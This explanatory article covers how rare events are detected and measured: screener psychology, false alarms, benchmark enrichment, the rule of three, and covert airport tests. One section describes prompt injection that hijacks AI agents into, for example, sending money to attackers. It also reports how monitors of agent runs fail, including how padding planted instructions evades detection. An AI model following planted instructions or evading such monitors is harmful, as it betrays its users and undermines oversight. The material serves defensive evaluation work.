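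The answers to the 19 tasks also suggest that "neglect" is too simple a description. About 11% of answers just repeated the detection rate, the classic sign of base-rate neglect, and this share was about the same in both formats. With percentages, another 6% repeated the base rate and ignored the test result. Nearly half of all answers matched neither the correct calculation nor any of the common errors the researchers looked for, so many people seem to have had no method at all. Weber and colleagues found that even when participants received counts, many converted them back into probabilities, which made the problem hard again.

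Counts are therefore worth using. Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues (2015), in *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, found that counts also help with more complicated problems, such as those with several tests. But a school board comparing scanners shouldn't have to do the calculation. A supplier can state the result directly, for example as "about 1,100 false alarms for each weapon found".

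### The prevalence effect

Staff who check alerts all day learn from experience how often the alerts are correct. If fewer than one alert in a thousand is correct, a guard may go months without finding a weapon, and people search differently when they rarely find anything.

In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for targets in cluttered pictures somewhat like X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

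Some of these misses happen because people accidentally press the wrong key. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff asked 20 young adults to find tools among pictures of toys, fruit, clothes and birds. Half of the participants could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

| Share of pictures with a tool | Missed, no corrections allowed | Missed, corrections allowed |
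|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

People had got used to pressing "absent" and sometimes noticed the tool just afterwards. Letting them correct an answer is simple in practice, since a screener can stop the conveyor belt and look again, but it seems to work only for easy searches. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites later experiments with harder pictures, in which the chance to correct an answer did not remove the effect.

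The main cause appears to be a shift in the searcher's criterion, the amount of evidence a person needs before reporting a target. In the bell-curve model, moving the criterion from 1.5 to 2.5 for a searcher with a d' of 3 raises the miss rate from 7% to 31%, close to the change that Wolfe and colleagues observed. It also cuts false alarms from 6.7% to 0.6%. The searcher can still distinguish targets from clutter as well as before. People also give up sooner when targets are rare. Eye-tracking studies reviewed in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* found that they look at fewer objects.

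*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), the largest synthesis so far, supports this reading. It combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. The criterion was stricter at low prevalence by 1.8 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.1), while d' changed by 0.13 standard deviations, with an interval that includes zero. The true criterion shift may be smaller than 1.8, because shifts tended to be larger in smaller studies and more than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

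The shift was also larger in experiments that told participants after every picture whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues conclude that such experiments may overstate the problem in workplaces with little feedback. An airport screener who passes a bag, for example, usually never learns whether it held a weapon. The results may not be overstated for a guard who searches everyone the scanner flags, because that guard learns of each false alert at once.

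For someone who sees only the flagged cases, the prevalence of targets equals the detector's precision, which is higher than the base rate. The imaginary scanner's precision of 0.09% is still lower than almost any prevalence that experimenters have tested. Most of the low-prevalence conditions in the meta-analysis had targets in 2–5% of pictures, and few went below 1%. Much lower prevalences are hard to test because they require so many pictures. At a prevalence of 0.001%, an experimenter would have to show two million pictures to include 20 targets.

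Mitroff and Biggs got around this with data from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players look for banned items in simulated X-rays of bags. Their study, *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* (2013), found that detection fell steeply as items became rarer. Players found items that appeared more than 1% of the time in 92% of cases, but those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time in only 27%, according to APS's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The rare and common items were different objects, so some of the gap may arise because the rare ones were harder to recognise. The result still suggests that a screener who often finds water bottles and scissors could remain poor at finding guns.

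### Professionals and real danger

Training does not remove the effect. Wolfe and colleagues (2013) tested 125 newly trained US airport screeners on simulated bags as part of their final evaluation. The screeners found a larger share of the threats when half the bags contained one than when 5% or fewer did. Godwin (2009) also found the effect in airport screeners.

The best evidence from real work comes from breast cancer screening. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013, *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a US hospital. They spread the cases over nine months, so cancer prevalence rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. None of the radiologists reported recognising an added case. Later, six of them read all 100 mammograms in a single laboratory session.

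| | Normal clinical work (about 1% cancer) | Laboratory session (50% cancer) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases reported as abnormal | 20% | 27% |

All six radiologists in the laboratory session found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so those seven were detectable. The difference in false alarms was not statistically significant. Besides prevalence, the two settings differed in that the radiologists in the laboratory knew they were in a study and that no patient's treatment depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful, which would have reduced the difference in missed cancers between the settings.

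An earlier laboratory study of radiologists by Gur and colleagues found no effect of prevalence on AUC. The two findings are compatible, because a change of criterion does not alter the AUC. A reanalysis of Gur's data found that the readers' confidence ratings had shifted with prevalence.

Unlike radiologists or students looking for a letter T, guards may be in danger themselves. A guard who misses a gun may be shot, and a false report may send armed police after a child. Fear could make guards report more of what they see or make them hesitate, and these tasks can't show which. The tasks also don't reproduce the noise of a school entrance or the pressure of a queue. There is some evidence that people miss threats more often when they are rare, even if the threats are serious. In *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, people missed even the most dangerous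 quarter of hazards about twice as often when hazards were rare, though the participants could not be hurt.

### Frequent false alarms

Designers of safety systems usually set alarm thresholds low to miss as little as possible. According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, the resulting false alarms can reduce people's trust, making them respond more slowly or less often. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect.

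Experiments have found false-alarm effects of different sizes. In *False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles*, drivers received warnings that an emergency vehicle was approaching. By the third event, drivers who had received only true warnings moved over more quickly than those who had received a false one. Two false warnings had no greater effect than one.

Other driving studies found that the reliability of warnings had little or no effect on whether drivers heeded them. Participants in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* ignored the warning sounds whether or not they were highly reliable. The same article cites simulator studies in which drivers complied about equally often at different false-alarm rates. In one study false alarms helped, because drivers who had stopped relying on the system coped better when it missed a real hazard.

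These results do not support any fixed share of false alerts at which people stop responding, such as Axelsson's limit of about half. They are also weak evidence of how people would respond to a detector whose alerts are almost all false. Nobody in the emergency-vehicle study received more than two false alarms, whereas the imaginary scanner raises about 1,100 for each weapon it finds. Moving a car over also takes far less effort than searching a bag or locking down a school.

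### Over-reliance on machine advice

People can also trust a machine too much. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes a randomised experiment in which readers saw a computer-suggested rating for each mammogram, some of which were deliberately wrong. With correct advice, readers were right about 80% of the time. With wrong advice, accuracy fell to 20% among inexperienced readers, 25% among moderately experienced ones and 46% among the most experienced. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* likewise found that young pathologists were the most vulnerable.

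Kunar and colleagues have studied computer prompts in searches for rare cancers. Accurate prompts reduce the low-prevalence effect, but inaccurate ones lead people to miss more cancers, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. This matters for detectors of rare events because they give no alert in most cases. If a baggage screener assumes that a bag without a prompt is safe, the screener will no longer catch the weapons that the software misses. Staff who look only at flagged cases have no chance of catching what the software misses.

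It is unclear how often over-reliance does harm in ordinary work. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls the evidence of impaired performance limited and notes that AI assistance has increased detection in breast screening and colonoscopy. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues published a large test at low prevalence in *The Lancet*, a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms.

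The trial measured the net effect of good and bad advice, while the mammography experiment isolated the effect of bad advice. An accurate system can therefore improve results overall even if people follow its errors. A gun detector that raises many more false alarms, with no equivalent of a biopsy to check them, might not improve results.

### Remedies for missed targets

Researchers have tried many ways of helping people find rare targets, and most have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several. Forcing people to wait before answering did not eliminate the low-prevalence effect. Using an eye tracker to show them which parts of a picture they had not yet looked at made no difference. Filming them improved detection at every prevalence but did not narrow the gap between rare and common targets. Results for adding a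 second reader are mixed. Chen and Howe note that a second reader may add little, partly because two searchers tend to miss the same targets.

Making targets less rare has been more successful. Wolfe and colleagues gave volunteers 1,000 simulated bags, 2% of which contained a weapon, and inserted ten bursts of 40 bags, half of which did. Volunteers received feedback only during the bursts. They missed no more weapons in the low-prevalence bags than in the bursts, but they raised more false alarms, as expected if they had adopted a more lenient criterion. The benefit of a burst also fades within a few dozen pictures.

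Chen and Howe tested a permanent version in two laboratory experiments with 34 participants each. They added artificial targets, raising overall prevalence from 4% to 44%, and compared this with the Australian system of two readers per mammogram, keeping the workload the same. With the added targets, participants reported more targets but also raised more false alarms, and there was no clear evidence that they were better at telling targets from non-targets. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial.

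Becker and colleagues had better results with "probes", which are extra pictures that always contain a target and are followed by feedback. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among Ls. Scattering 50 probes among 250 ordinary pictures raised the detection rate without measurably increasing false alarms, although false alarms were so rare that a small increase would have been hard to see.

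In their second experiment, the students looked for two targets, a T and an O. When every probe contained the same target, students became better at finding that target but not the other. Eye tracking in a third experiment suggested that this happened because probes drew people's eyes towards shapes like those of the targets they had seen most often. Probes that show only metal pistols might therefore not help people detect a plastic gun or a bomb.

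Airports already use a similar method called threat image projection, which inserts recorded X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the images of passengers' real bags. Many countries require it. When a screener reports one of the inserted images, the system reveals that it was fictional. The system also records each screener's hit rate. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who fall below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

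Published hit rates of about 80–90% are for projected images, not real weapons. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners at a European airport rated 600 projected images and judged 34% of them unrealistic in some way, for example because a gun seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or lay where no attacker would hide it. They judged 65% of the images of loose items in trays unrealistic, but only 8% of the images of bags. Screeners who learn to spot such flaws can score well without becoming better at finding weapons. Neither this study nor the probe experiments measured whether projection helps screeners find real weapons.

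Inserted cases also let evaluators measure staff performance, whether or not they improve it. Evaluators know where the targets are, so they can count how many the staff miss during normal work. Evans and colleagues suggested making this a routine check in breast screening. They had to keep the fictional cases from affecting real patients, and told a radiologist that a case was fictional only when the radiologist tried to file an abnormal report. A school that inserted fictional gun alerts would need an equally reliable way to stop them before anyone called the police.

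## Benchmark tests and how many cases they need

A benchmark is a fixed collection of labelled recordings that measures the software alone, whereas cases inserted into a normal working day, like the extra mammograms in Evans and colleagues' study, measure how well staff find targets. Anyone who has the collection can run a detector on it, count the errors and compare them with other detectors' errors.

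### How evaluators build a benchmark

Evaluators gather recordings, have people label them, and divide the labeled recordings into a training set and a test set. Developers use the training set to fit the detector and choose its threshold. Evaluators then count its errors on the test set. If developers choose the threshold after seeing the test results, they will tend to pick one that happens to suit those cases, and the detector will look better than it is.

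Recording people at random would capture almost no events. If one person in 100,000 carries a weapon, evaluators would need about 10 million recordings to collect 100 carriers. They therefore add events deliberately, by filming actors with guns, taking material from past investigations or generating examples with a computer. In the finished collection, events may be as common as harmless cases.

This enrichment inflates precision, so evaluators have to recalculate it for the real base rate. The recalculation is reliable only if the events in the benchmark resemble real events and the harmless cases resemble those the detector will screen in use.

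### Rare attacks on AI agents

Research on hijacked AI agents shows how much a detector's test results depend on the choice of test cases. AI agents carry out tasks by calling tools such as email clients and payment services. An attacker can plant instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads, and the agent may then follow them, for example by sending the attacker money. Several research groups have built detectors that use the record of an agent's tool calls to flag runs that look hijacked.

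In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi and colleagues (2026) audited eleven evaluations of such detectors. Attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the cases in the test sets that mixed them with harmless runs. None of the evaluations varied that share to see how the results would change if attacks were rarer. Five included a partial test on data from a second source, and the other six included none. The audit was not a systematic review and may have missed some studies.

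Abbasi and colleagues then tested several detectors themselves on AgentDrift, a benchmark of 12,536 agent runs that a language model generated. Its test set has 831 hijacked runs and 825 harmless ones, and 225 of the harmless runs are hard negatives. One detector, a simple statistical model that used the names of the tools an agent had called and features such as the length of the run, had an AUC of 0.879. With its threshold set to catch 80% of the hijacked runs in the training data, it caught 77% of those in the test data and wrongly flagged 19% of the harmless runs.

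| Share of runs that are hijacked | Precision | False alerts for each correct one |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (the test set as built) | 80% | 0.25 |
| 2% | 7.6% | 12 |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | about 250 |

Every row uses the same detector and threshold. At a 2% attack rate, a security team would receive 203 alerts for every 1,000 runs, and about 188 of them would be false, so the team would have less reason to trust the alerts than the first row alone might suggest. Nobody knows the real share of hijacked runs, but Abbasi and colleagues expect it to be small. The lowest rate in their main tests, 1%, reflects the size of their data.

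The choice of harmless cases had a similar effect. The detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless runs but 39% of hard negatives, so its precision at a 2% attack rate depended on how many hard negatives the test included.

| Harmless cases in the test | False-alarm rate | Precision at a 2% attack rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary runs only | 11.8% | 11.7% |
| 73% ordinary runs, 27% hard negatives | 19.2% | 7.6% |
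| Hard negatives only | 38.7% | 3.9% |

The people who build a benchmark choose its mix of harmless cases, and they rarely know the mix where someone will use the detector. A single false-alarm rate for a weapon scanner is therefore of little use to a school. If the supplier gave separate rates for people with laptops, people with umbrellas and people with empty pockets, the school could weight them by what its pupils carry. Abbasi and colleagues likewise ask evaluators of agent detectors to report the false-alarm rate for each type of harmless case.

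### From one benchmark to another

The program that generated AgentDrift used a different template for each category of run, and one of the detectors that appeared to have solved the problem had learned to recognise the templates. This detector only counted words and pairs of words in the text of each run, but it had an AUC of 0.999 on AgentDrift and raised no false alarms. The researchers looked at which words it relied on and found that "2026", which has nothing to do with hijacking, appeared in 74% of the ordinary harmless runs used for training but in fewer than 5% of the hijacked ones.

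The researchers then tested their AgentDrift-trained detectors on AgentDojo, a benchmark that includes recorded runs of commercial AI models. All five types had AUCs between 0.47 and 0.52, which is no better than guessing. The word-counting detector flagged nothing. When they trained it on part of AgentDojo instead, its AUC there was 0.996, but again for a poor reason. Five fixed attack phrases appeared in 99.6% of the hijacked runs and in none of the harmless ones, so searching for them worked just as well.

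These results come from one pair of benchmarks, tested in one direction. The benchmarks differ in several ways, including their tools, attacks and definitions of a hijacked run, so the experiment can't show which difference caused the failure. But it does show that a nearly perfect score on one benchmark can fail to predict performance elsewhere.

Hiding the names of the tools isolated one possible cause. It imitates an agent that uses tools the detector has never seen.

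| Detector | AUC with all tool names known | AUC with none known |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network that reads the sequence of tool calls | 0.936 | 0.674 |
| Statistical model using tools and behaviour | 0.879 | 0.787 |
| Statistical model using behaviour only | 0.830 | 0.830 |

The ranking reversed completely, and the model using tools and behaviour had already lost its lead over the model using behaviour alone when about half the tool names were hidden. The neural network's false-alarm rate also rose from 4.5% to 74%, because the researchers kept the threshold set during training. The network had never seen an unknown tool before, so its response to one was essentially arbitrary. Hiding some tool names at random during training largely fixed both problems. This suggests that developers can prepare a detector for a change they expect, though they can't do so for changes nobody has thought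 of.

One detector, Meta's AlignmentCheck, did work on both benchmarks. It uses a language model to check whether each of the agent's actions serves the user's request, and it was not trained on either benchmark. With a Llama model, it reached an AUC of 0.93 on AgentDojo, but its precision at a 2% attack rate was only about 10%. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, its precision was 32% on AgentDojo and 5% on AgentDrift. Meta had evaluated the monitor's instructions on AgentDojo, so the results there may be too favourable.

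### Past cases and real uploads

OpenAI's classifier for images of child sexual abuse is a rare case where a test on curated data can be compared with a test on real uploads. Platforms recognise known abuse images by comparing digital fingerprints, and use classifiers to find images that nobody has identified before. OpenAI released its classifier in November 2026 with a model card, a document that describes how developers built and tested a model (OpenAI, 2026). According to Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, platforms had until then relied on a handful of classifiers whose makers published almost nothing about their performance.

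The curated data came from past cases. The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which receives reports of online abuse, helped OpenAI train and evaluate the classifier on restricted material. Because people had already labelled these images, OpenAI could calculate detection rates, including rates for different groups of children. The classifier's main signal detected 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. It therefore missed images of Black children 2.5 to 4 times as often as images of children in the other groups.

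An overall detection rate could easily have hidden this gap. If one image in ten were tagged as Black and the classifier caught 87% of the rest, the overall rate would still be 84%. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance unless the groups were very small. Even with only 100 images in each group, a 23-point gap would be almost four times its standard error.

Rodriguez and colleagues credit OpenAI for publishing the gap and call on it to investigate the cause. They note that other developers publish no such figures, so nobody can tell whether their classifiers are better or worse. They also note that US racial categories do not measure physical appearance, and that classifiers trained on other collections, such as the UK's Child Abuse Imagery Database, probably perform differently. Whether the gap also exists on real platforms depends on how closely the test images resemble the images people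 upload.

Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* argues that if a platform knows its classifier's weaknesses, it can compensate, for example by sending the kinds of images the classifier handles poorly to human reviewers. This is easier when the weakness is with drawings than when it is with a racial group, because sorting images by race would require software to guess the child's race first.

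The test on real uploads compared the new classifier with OpenAI's existing tool. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images while finding about the same number of abuse images. The images it flagged were about twice as likely to show abuse, which follows from the other two results. If the old tool flagged 100 images, the new one would flag 52. With the same number of correct flags, precision rises by a factor of 100 ÷ 52, or about 1.9.

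Neither tool's precision can be calculated from these comparisons. If the old tool's precision was 5%, the new one's is about 10%, and false alarms have fallen by half. If the old tool's was 40%, the new one's is 77%, and false alarms have fallen by 80%. The old tool's precision can't have been much above 52%, because the new tool would then have more correct flags than total flags.

The comparison does not give a detection rate either, because images that both tools miss have no effect on it.

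Estimating precision on real uploads is easier because reviewers only have to check the flagged images. At fal, which tried the classifier early, reviewers confirmed 72% of its high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse images. Precision across all flags is probably lower, since less confident flags are likely to be wrong more often. Another company, invideo AI, said one in four flagged cases led to a ban. This doesn't measure precision, because a company may decide against a ban even when a flag is correct, or ban someone for a different offence. SafetyKit's 90% figure is a detection rate, but only for drawings and animations that sexualise children.

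### How many trials a claim needs

A benchmark with too few cases gives uncertain results, even if the cases are perfectly realistic. At a 2% attack rate, the Claude version of AlignmentCheck has an estimated precision of 32%, which depends on about 15 false alarms among 392 harmless runs. The 95% confidence interval runs from 20% to 59%, so it is unclear whether most of the detector's alerts would be false.

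A detector that makes no errors in a test presents the same problem in a less obvious form. Suppose it detects every one of n test weapons. If its true miss rate is m and the trials are independent, the probability of this result is:

P(no misses in n trials) = (1 − m)ⁿ

Statisticians set this probability to 5% and solve for m to find the highest miss rate that is reasonably compatible with a perfect result. The solution is close to 3 ÷ n, a shortcut called the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For example, after 30 detections in 30 trials, the true miss rate could still be about 10%. The same rule applies to false alarms if n is the number of harmless cases.

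| Claim to support with 95% confidence | Trials needed with no errors | Trials needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate below 10% | 29 | 46 |
| Miss rate below 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Miss rate below 1% | 299 | 473 |
| False-alarm rate below 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |
| False-alarm rate below 9 in a million | about 333,000 | about 527,000 |

Supporting a claim of 99% detection takes 299 detections in a row. The 2017 handgun detector had a 90% detection rate on only 30 scenes, so its true rate could have been as low as 76%.

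The last row of the table is the false-alarm rate at which half of the example scanner's alerts would be correct. To show that its scanner's rate was that low, a school where 1,000 people enter each day would have to run it for 333 days, almost two school years, without a false alarm. The word-counting detector raised no false alarms on 825 harmless runs, but its false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.4%. If a weapon scanner had that false-alarm rate and a similar detection rate of 76%, only 0.2% of its alerts would be correct.

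A good detector can also fail a test that allows no errors. A detector with a true detection rate of 99.5% misses half as many weapons as a 99% claim allows, but it would detect all 299 weapons only about 22% of the time. Evaluators should therefore plan for more trials and decide in advance how many errors to allow. If they instead repeat a 299-weapon test until the detector passes, even one that falls just short of the target will eventually pass.

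These numbers are valid only if the trials are independent, and in many tests they are not. Suppose that evaluators carry ten different guns through a scanner 30 times each, and the scanner detects all 300. If each type of gun is either always detectable or never detectable, the 29 repeats for each gun add no information, and the test has only ten independent trials. The miss rate across types of gun could then be as high as 26%. Consecutive frames of the same video are even more alike than repeated scans of the same gun. When Abbasi and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for AgentDojo, they resampled groups of runs on the same task, because such runs are likely to be similar.

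### Searching unflagged cases for misses

When events are rare, evaluators can almost never replace artificial events by checking a random sample of real, unflagged cases for misses. To have a 95% chance of finding the one weapon that the example scanner missed, guards would need to search about 940,000 of the 990,000 unflagged people.

Finding nothing in a smaller search gives very little evidence about how well the scanner works. If a useless scanner had missed all ten weapons, a search of 10,000 unflagged people would still find none about 90% of the time, compared with 99% for the original scanner. By the rule of three, an empty search of that size only shows that fewer than about 300 in a million unflagged people carry a weapon, which is 30 times the number of weapons in the whole crowd.

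Searching people who scored just below the threshold is more efficient. In the bell-curve model, about 89% of the scanner's misses fall within one standard deviation below the threshold, along with only about 8% of harmless people. Searching 10,000 people from this band has about an 11% chance of finding the missed weapon. When evaluators estimate the total number of misses, they have to account for having searched some groups more heavily than others.

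Searching people who score just below the alarm threshold works best for finding weapons the scanner almost recognised. If a scanner responds only to metal, someone with a plastic gun will score about the same as someone with empty pockets, far below the range that the guards search. Evaluators may therefore find a few borderline misses but overlook a whole category of weapon.

### A few wrong labels

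Labeling errors matter more when events are rare. Suppose that evaluators label images of a million people, 10 of whom have a gun, and mistakenly label one harmless image in 10,000 as showing a gun. Their data will contain about 100 false gun labels and 10 correct ones. A perfect detector flags only the 10 real guns, so its measured detection rate is 10 in 110, or 9%.

In a benchmark of 10,000 events and 10,000 harmless cases, the same labelling error rate would mislabel one harmless case as a gun, which would hardly change the result. Enrichment therefore protects the measured detection rate from this kind of mistake, but it gives less protection when measuring a very low false-alarm rate. If three real guns are missed in the labelling of 333,000 harmless images, a detector that finds them appears to have raised three false alarms, and evaluators may reject it because of these correct detections.

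The usual remedy is to have experts re-examine every case where the label and the detector disagree. This corrects many mistakes, but it doesn't catch events that both the labeller and the detector missed, so the corrected detection rate can be too high. The problem is worst when staff examine only flagged cases and treat all others as harmless. The measured detection rate is then 100% however many events the detector misses, because a missed event is never labelled as an event.

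A benchmark's definition of the event can produce wrong labels. In some AgentDojo attacks, the attacker's goal is to stop the agent from completing its task, and the benchmark labels such a run as hijacked whenever the task is incomplete. A run in which the agent ignored the attack but failed for an unrelated reason would get the same label. These attacks account for 101 of the 2,294 runs labelled as hijacked in the study, so mislabelling could lower the measured detection rate of a detector that recognised every true hijacking by up to about four percentage points.

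### What staged and synthetic events leave out

Because real events are scarce, many benchmarks use staged or generated events, which can differ from real ones in ways that help the detector. If an evaluator films every gun scene in one studio and every harmless scene in a school corridor, a detector can score perfectly by recognising the studio. A simple check is to remove the gun from each picture and run the test again. If the detector still separates the two groups, it was responding to something other than the gun. Abbasi and colleagues propose a similar check for agent detectors, which is to run a simple word-counting model on the benchmark and see whether superficial features are enough to solve it.

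Tool output length was another such feature in their own data. Outputs tended to be shorter in hijacked AgentDrift runs than in harmless ones, even at steps the attack had not affected, and several detectors relied on this difference. When the researchers added 1,200 characters of padding to the planted instructions, the detection rate of the model using tools and behaviour fell from 77% to 3%, and the neural network's fell from 68% to zero. An adaptive attacker could add such padding, although the researchers did not test whether a padded attack would still hijack an agent.

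A detector can also score better on generated events when it runs on a model similar to the one that generated them. A Llama model wrote the AgentDrift runs, and AlignmentCheck's AUC on them was 0.856 when it ran on Llama and 0.817 when it ran on Claude. On AgentDojo, the Claude version scored very slightly higher. The two models differ in other ways, but judging text written by a Llama model may have helped the Llama version.

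Staged events leave out behaviour that actors don't think to reproduce. A person who plans to attack a school may walk differently from a volunteer who knows that nothing bad will happen, and may wear unusual clothes or carry a home-made weapon instead of a training pistol. Some of these differences would make detection easier and others harder, so evaluators can't assume that a detector will do at least as well in a real attack as in a staged test.

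Real cases from past investigations avoid the artificial details, but they include only abuse that somebody discovered. If earlier software discovered much of it, the collection will contain many images of the kind that software finds easily and few of the kind it misses. A classifier can then have a high detection rate on past cases and still miss the images that every earlier tool missed.

### Extrapolating beyond the data

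Testing 333,000 harmless cases is expensive, and collecting thousands of real events is often impossible. Extreme-value theory can partly substitute for this data. Statisticians use it to estimate the likelihood of events more extreme than any on record, such as a flood higher than any before it. It can use the detector's scores on cases it classified correctly. Under the rule of three, a weapon that scored just above the threshold counts simply as a success, but the narrow margin suggests that a slightly less recognisable weapon would have been missed.

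*Extreme Binary Classification* (Gruffaz, Fawad and Nevalainen, 2026) applies the theory to detectors that need a miss rate far below 1 ÷ N, where N is the number of known events. The obvious method, placing the threshold at the lowest score of any known event, falls short because a new event from the same source has a 1 in N + 1 chance of scoring lower still. With 100 known events, the expected miss rate is about 1%, and the probability that the true miss rate is below 0.1% is only 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10%. Raising that probability to 95% would take about 3,000 events, the same number as in the table above.

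To do better with the same 100 events, the threshold has to lie below the lowest known score, and the theory estimates how far below. Just as averages of many measurements tend to follow a bell curve, the extreme ends of many distributions tend towards a single family of shapes. Suppose that u is a score near the low end. Among events that score below u, the share that score lower by more than a distance y is approximately:

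(1 + ξ × y ÷ β)^(−1 ÷ ξ)

Here β describes how spread out the low scores are, and ξ (xi) describes how quickly the tail thins out. If ξ is negative, no event can score below a certain limit. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y ÷ β), and the share shrinks by the same factor with each equal step down. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy and very low scores are more common.

For example, suppose that 10 of the 100 known weapons score below 0.60, by 0.05 on average, and that ξ is zero, so the estimate of β is 0.05. To miss only 0.1% of all weapons, the detector can miss at most 1% of those that score below 0.60. Solving e^(−y ÷ 0.05) = 0.01 gives y = 0.23, so the threshold should be 0.37. The lowest of the 100 known weapons would typically score around 0.45. The lower threshold will also flag more harmless cases, and in some applications it will flag far too many.

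The answer depends heavily on the assumed shape of the tail. If ξ were really 0.3 and the average distance below 0.60 were still 0.05, a threshold of 0.37 would miss about 0.26% of weapons, more than twice the target. Ten low scores are far too few to tell the two shapes apart. Gruffaz and colleagues assume that ξ is zero or negative, because a heavy tail could require a threshold so low that the detector would flag every harmless case. They also assume that the tail approaches its theoretical shape quickly, though not every common distribution does, and they call their analysis an optimistic scenario. They report that their method compared favourably with existing ones on four real datasets. Such a comparison can check a very low miss rate only if researchers fit the method to a few events and hold back many more for testing.

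Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used a similar idea to predict how often AI models would behave dangerously after release, for example by helping someone make a chemical weapon. They estimated the probability, however small, that each test prompt would produce the unwanted response, then extrapolated from the highest of these probabilities to the highest they would expect among many more prompts. Their forecasts worked for up to about a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested. The method forecasts a model's behaviour rather than testing a detector, but evaluators could extrapolate the highest scores of harmless cases in the same way to estimate a very low false-alarm rate.

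Both methods assume that future cases come from the same source as the test cases. Suppose that one person in 50,000 carries a musical instrument that always triggers the scanner. A test on 10,000 people has an 82% chance of including no such person, and nobody could infer from the other people's scores that such instruments exist. Once the scanner is in use, these instruments alone would cause 20 false alarms per million people, more than twice the target of nine.

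## Covert tests and attackers who adapt

Benchmarks measure how software performs on recordings. In a covert test, people try to sneak a weapon or an imitation bomb past a working detector and its staff, and the organisers count how many succeed. The longest public record of such tests comes from US airports, although the government classifies most of the results.

### What a covert test measures

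A checkpoint stops a weapon only if the machine alerts, the rules call for a check that would find the weapon, and the officer does that check properly. Suppose a scanner alerts on 90% of weapons, and officers find the weapon after 70% of those alerts. The checkpoint then stops 63% of weapons, and a covert test would measure that rate rather than the scanner's 90%. Roth (2015), then inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security, told senators in *Discussing the Transportation Security Administration’s Efforts to Address Inspector General Findings* that his auditors had tested "the system as a whole" and had found failures in technology, procedures and human performance.

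The result of a covert test doesn't show whether the scanner or the officers need improvement. A checkpoint stops 63% of weapons if its scanner flags 90% and officers find 70% of those, or if its scanner flags 70% and officers find 90% of those. The first checkpoint needs better training, and the second needs a better scanner. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens US air passengers, has struggled to record the causes of failures. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Transportation Security* (2008) that TSA inspectors did not systematically record why tests failed. Officials replied that failures often have several causes, and that a machine may fail to alert because the testers built the test item badly. TSA later required testers to attribute each failure to a lack of knowledge, a lack of skill or a failure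 to take a step seriously enough. GAO observed this process for *Aviation Security* (2019), and the testers it asked said they chose one of the three causes by default after ruling out the others.

Covert tests can't measure false alarms either, because every tester carries a test item. Officers who searched everyone thoroughly would do very well on these tests, even if the queues became very long. A covert detection rate therefore means little unless we also know what share of ordinary passengers the officers searched over the same period.

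### Tests that staff recognise

Staff in a laboratory test know that they are being tested and that targets will be common. The radiologists in Evans and colleagues' study missed far fewer cancers in the laboratory than in normal work. Fictional threat images appear on airport officers' screens during normal work, but they test only how well an officer reads an X-ray. A covert test covers the whole checkpoint under normal conditions, as long as it stays secret.

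TSA's data suggest that covert tests overstate detection rates when staff can recognise them. Teams based at each airport and teams sent by headquarters ran the same tests, and GAO compared their results for 12,000 tests in fiscal year 2017 and about 3,600 in the first half of 2018. At checkpoints, the headquarters teams recorded lower detection rates in all three half-year periods, each time by more than TSA's limit for trustworthy results. At one airport, the official in charge of local tests routinely stood at the checkpoint during them. At another, an officer said staff often recognised a test because the local team always used the same bag.

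Some of the gap may have come from the test items, because about 80 local teams bought some of the materials themselves and may have made items that were easier to find. The two sets of results agreed for checked bags, possibly because the officers who screen them rarely see the person who brought them.

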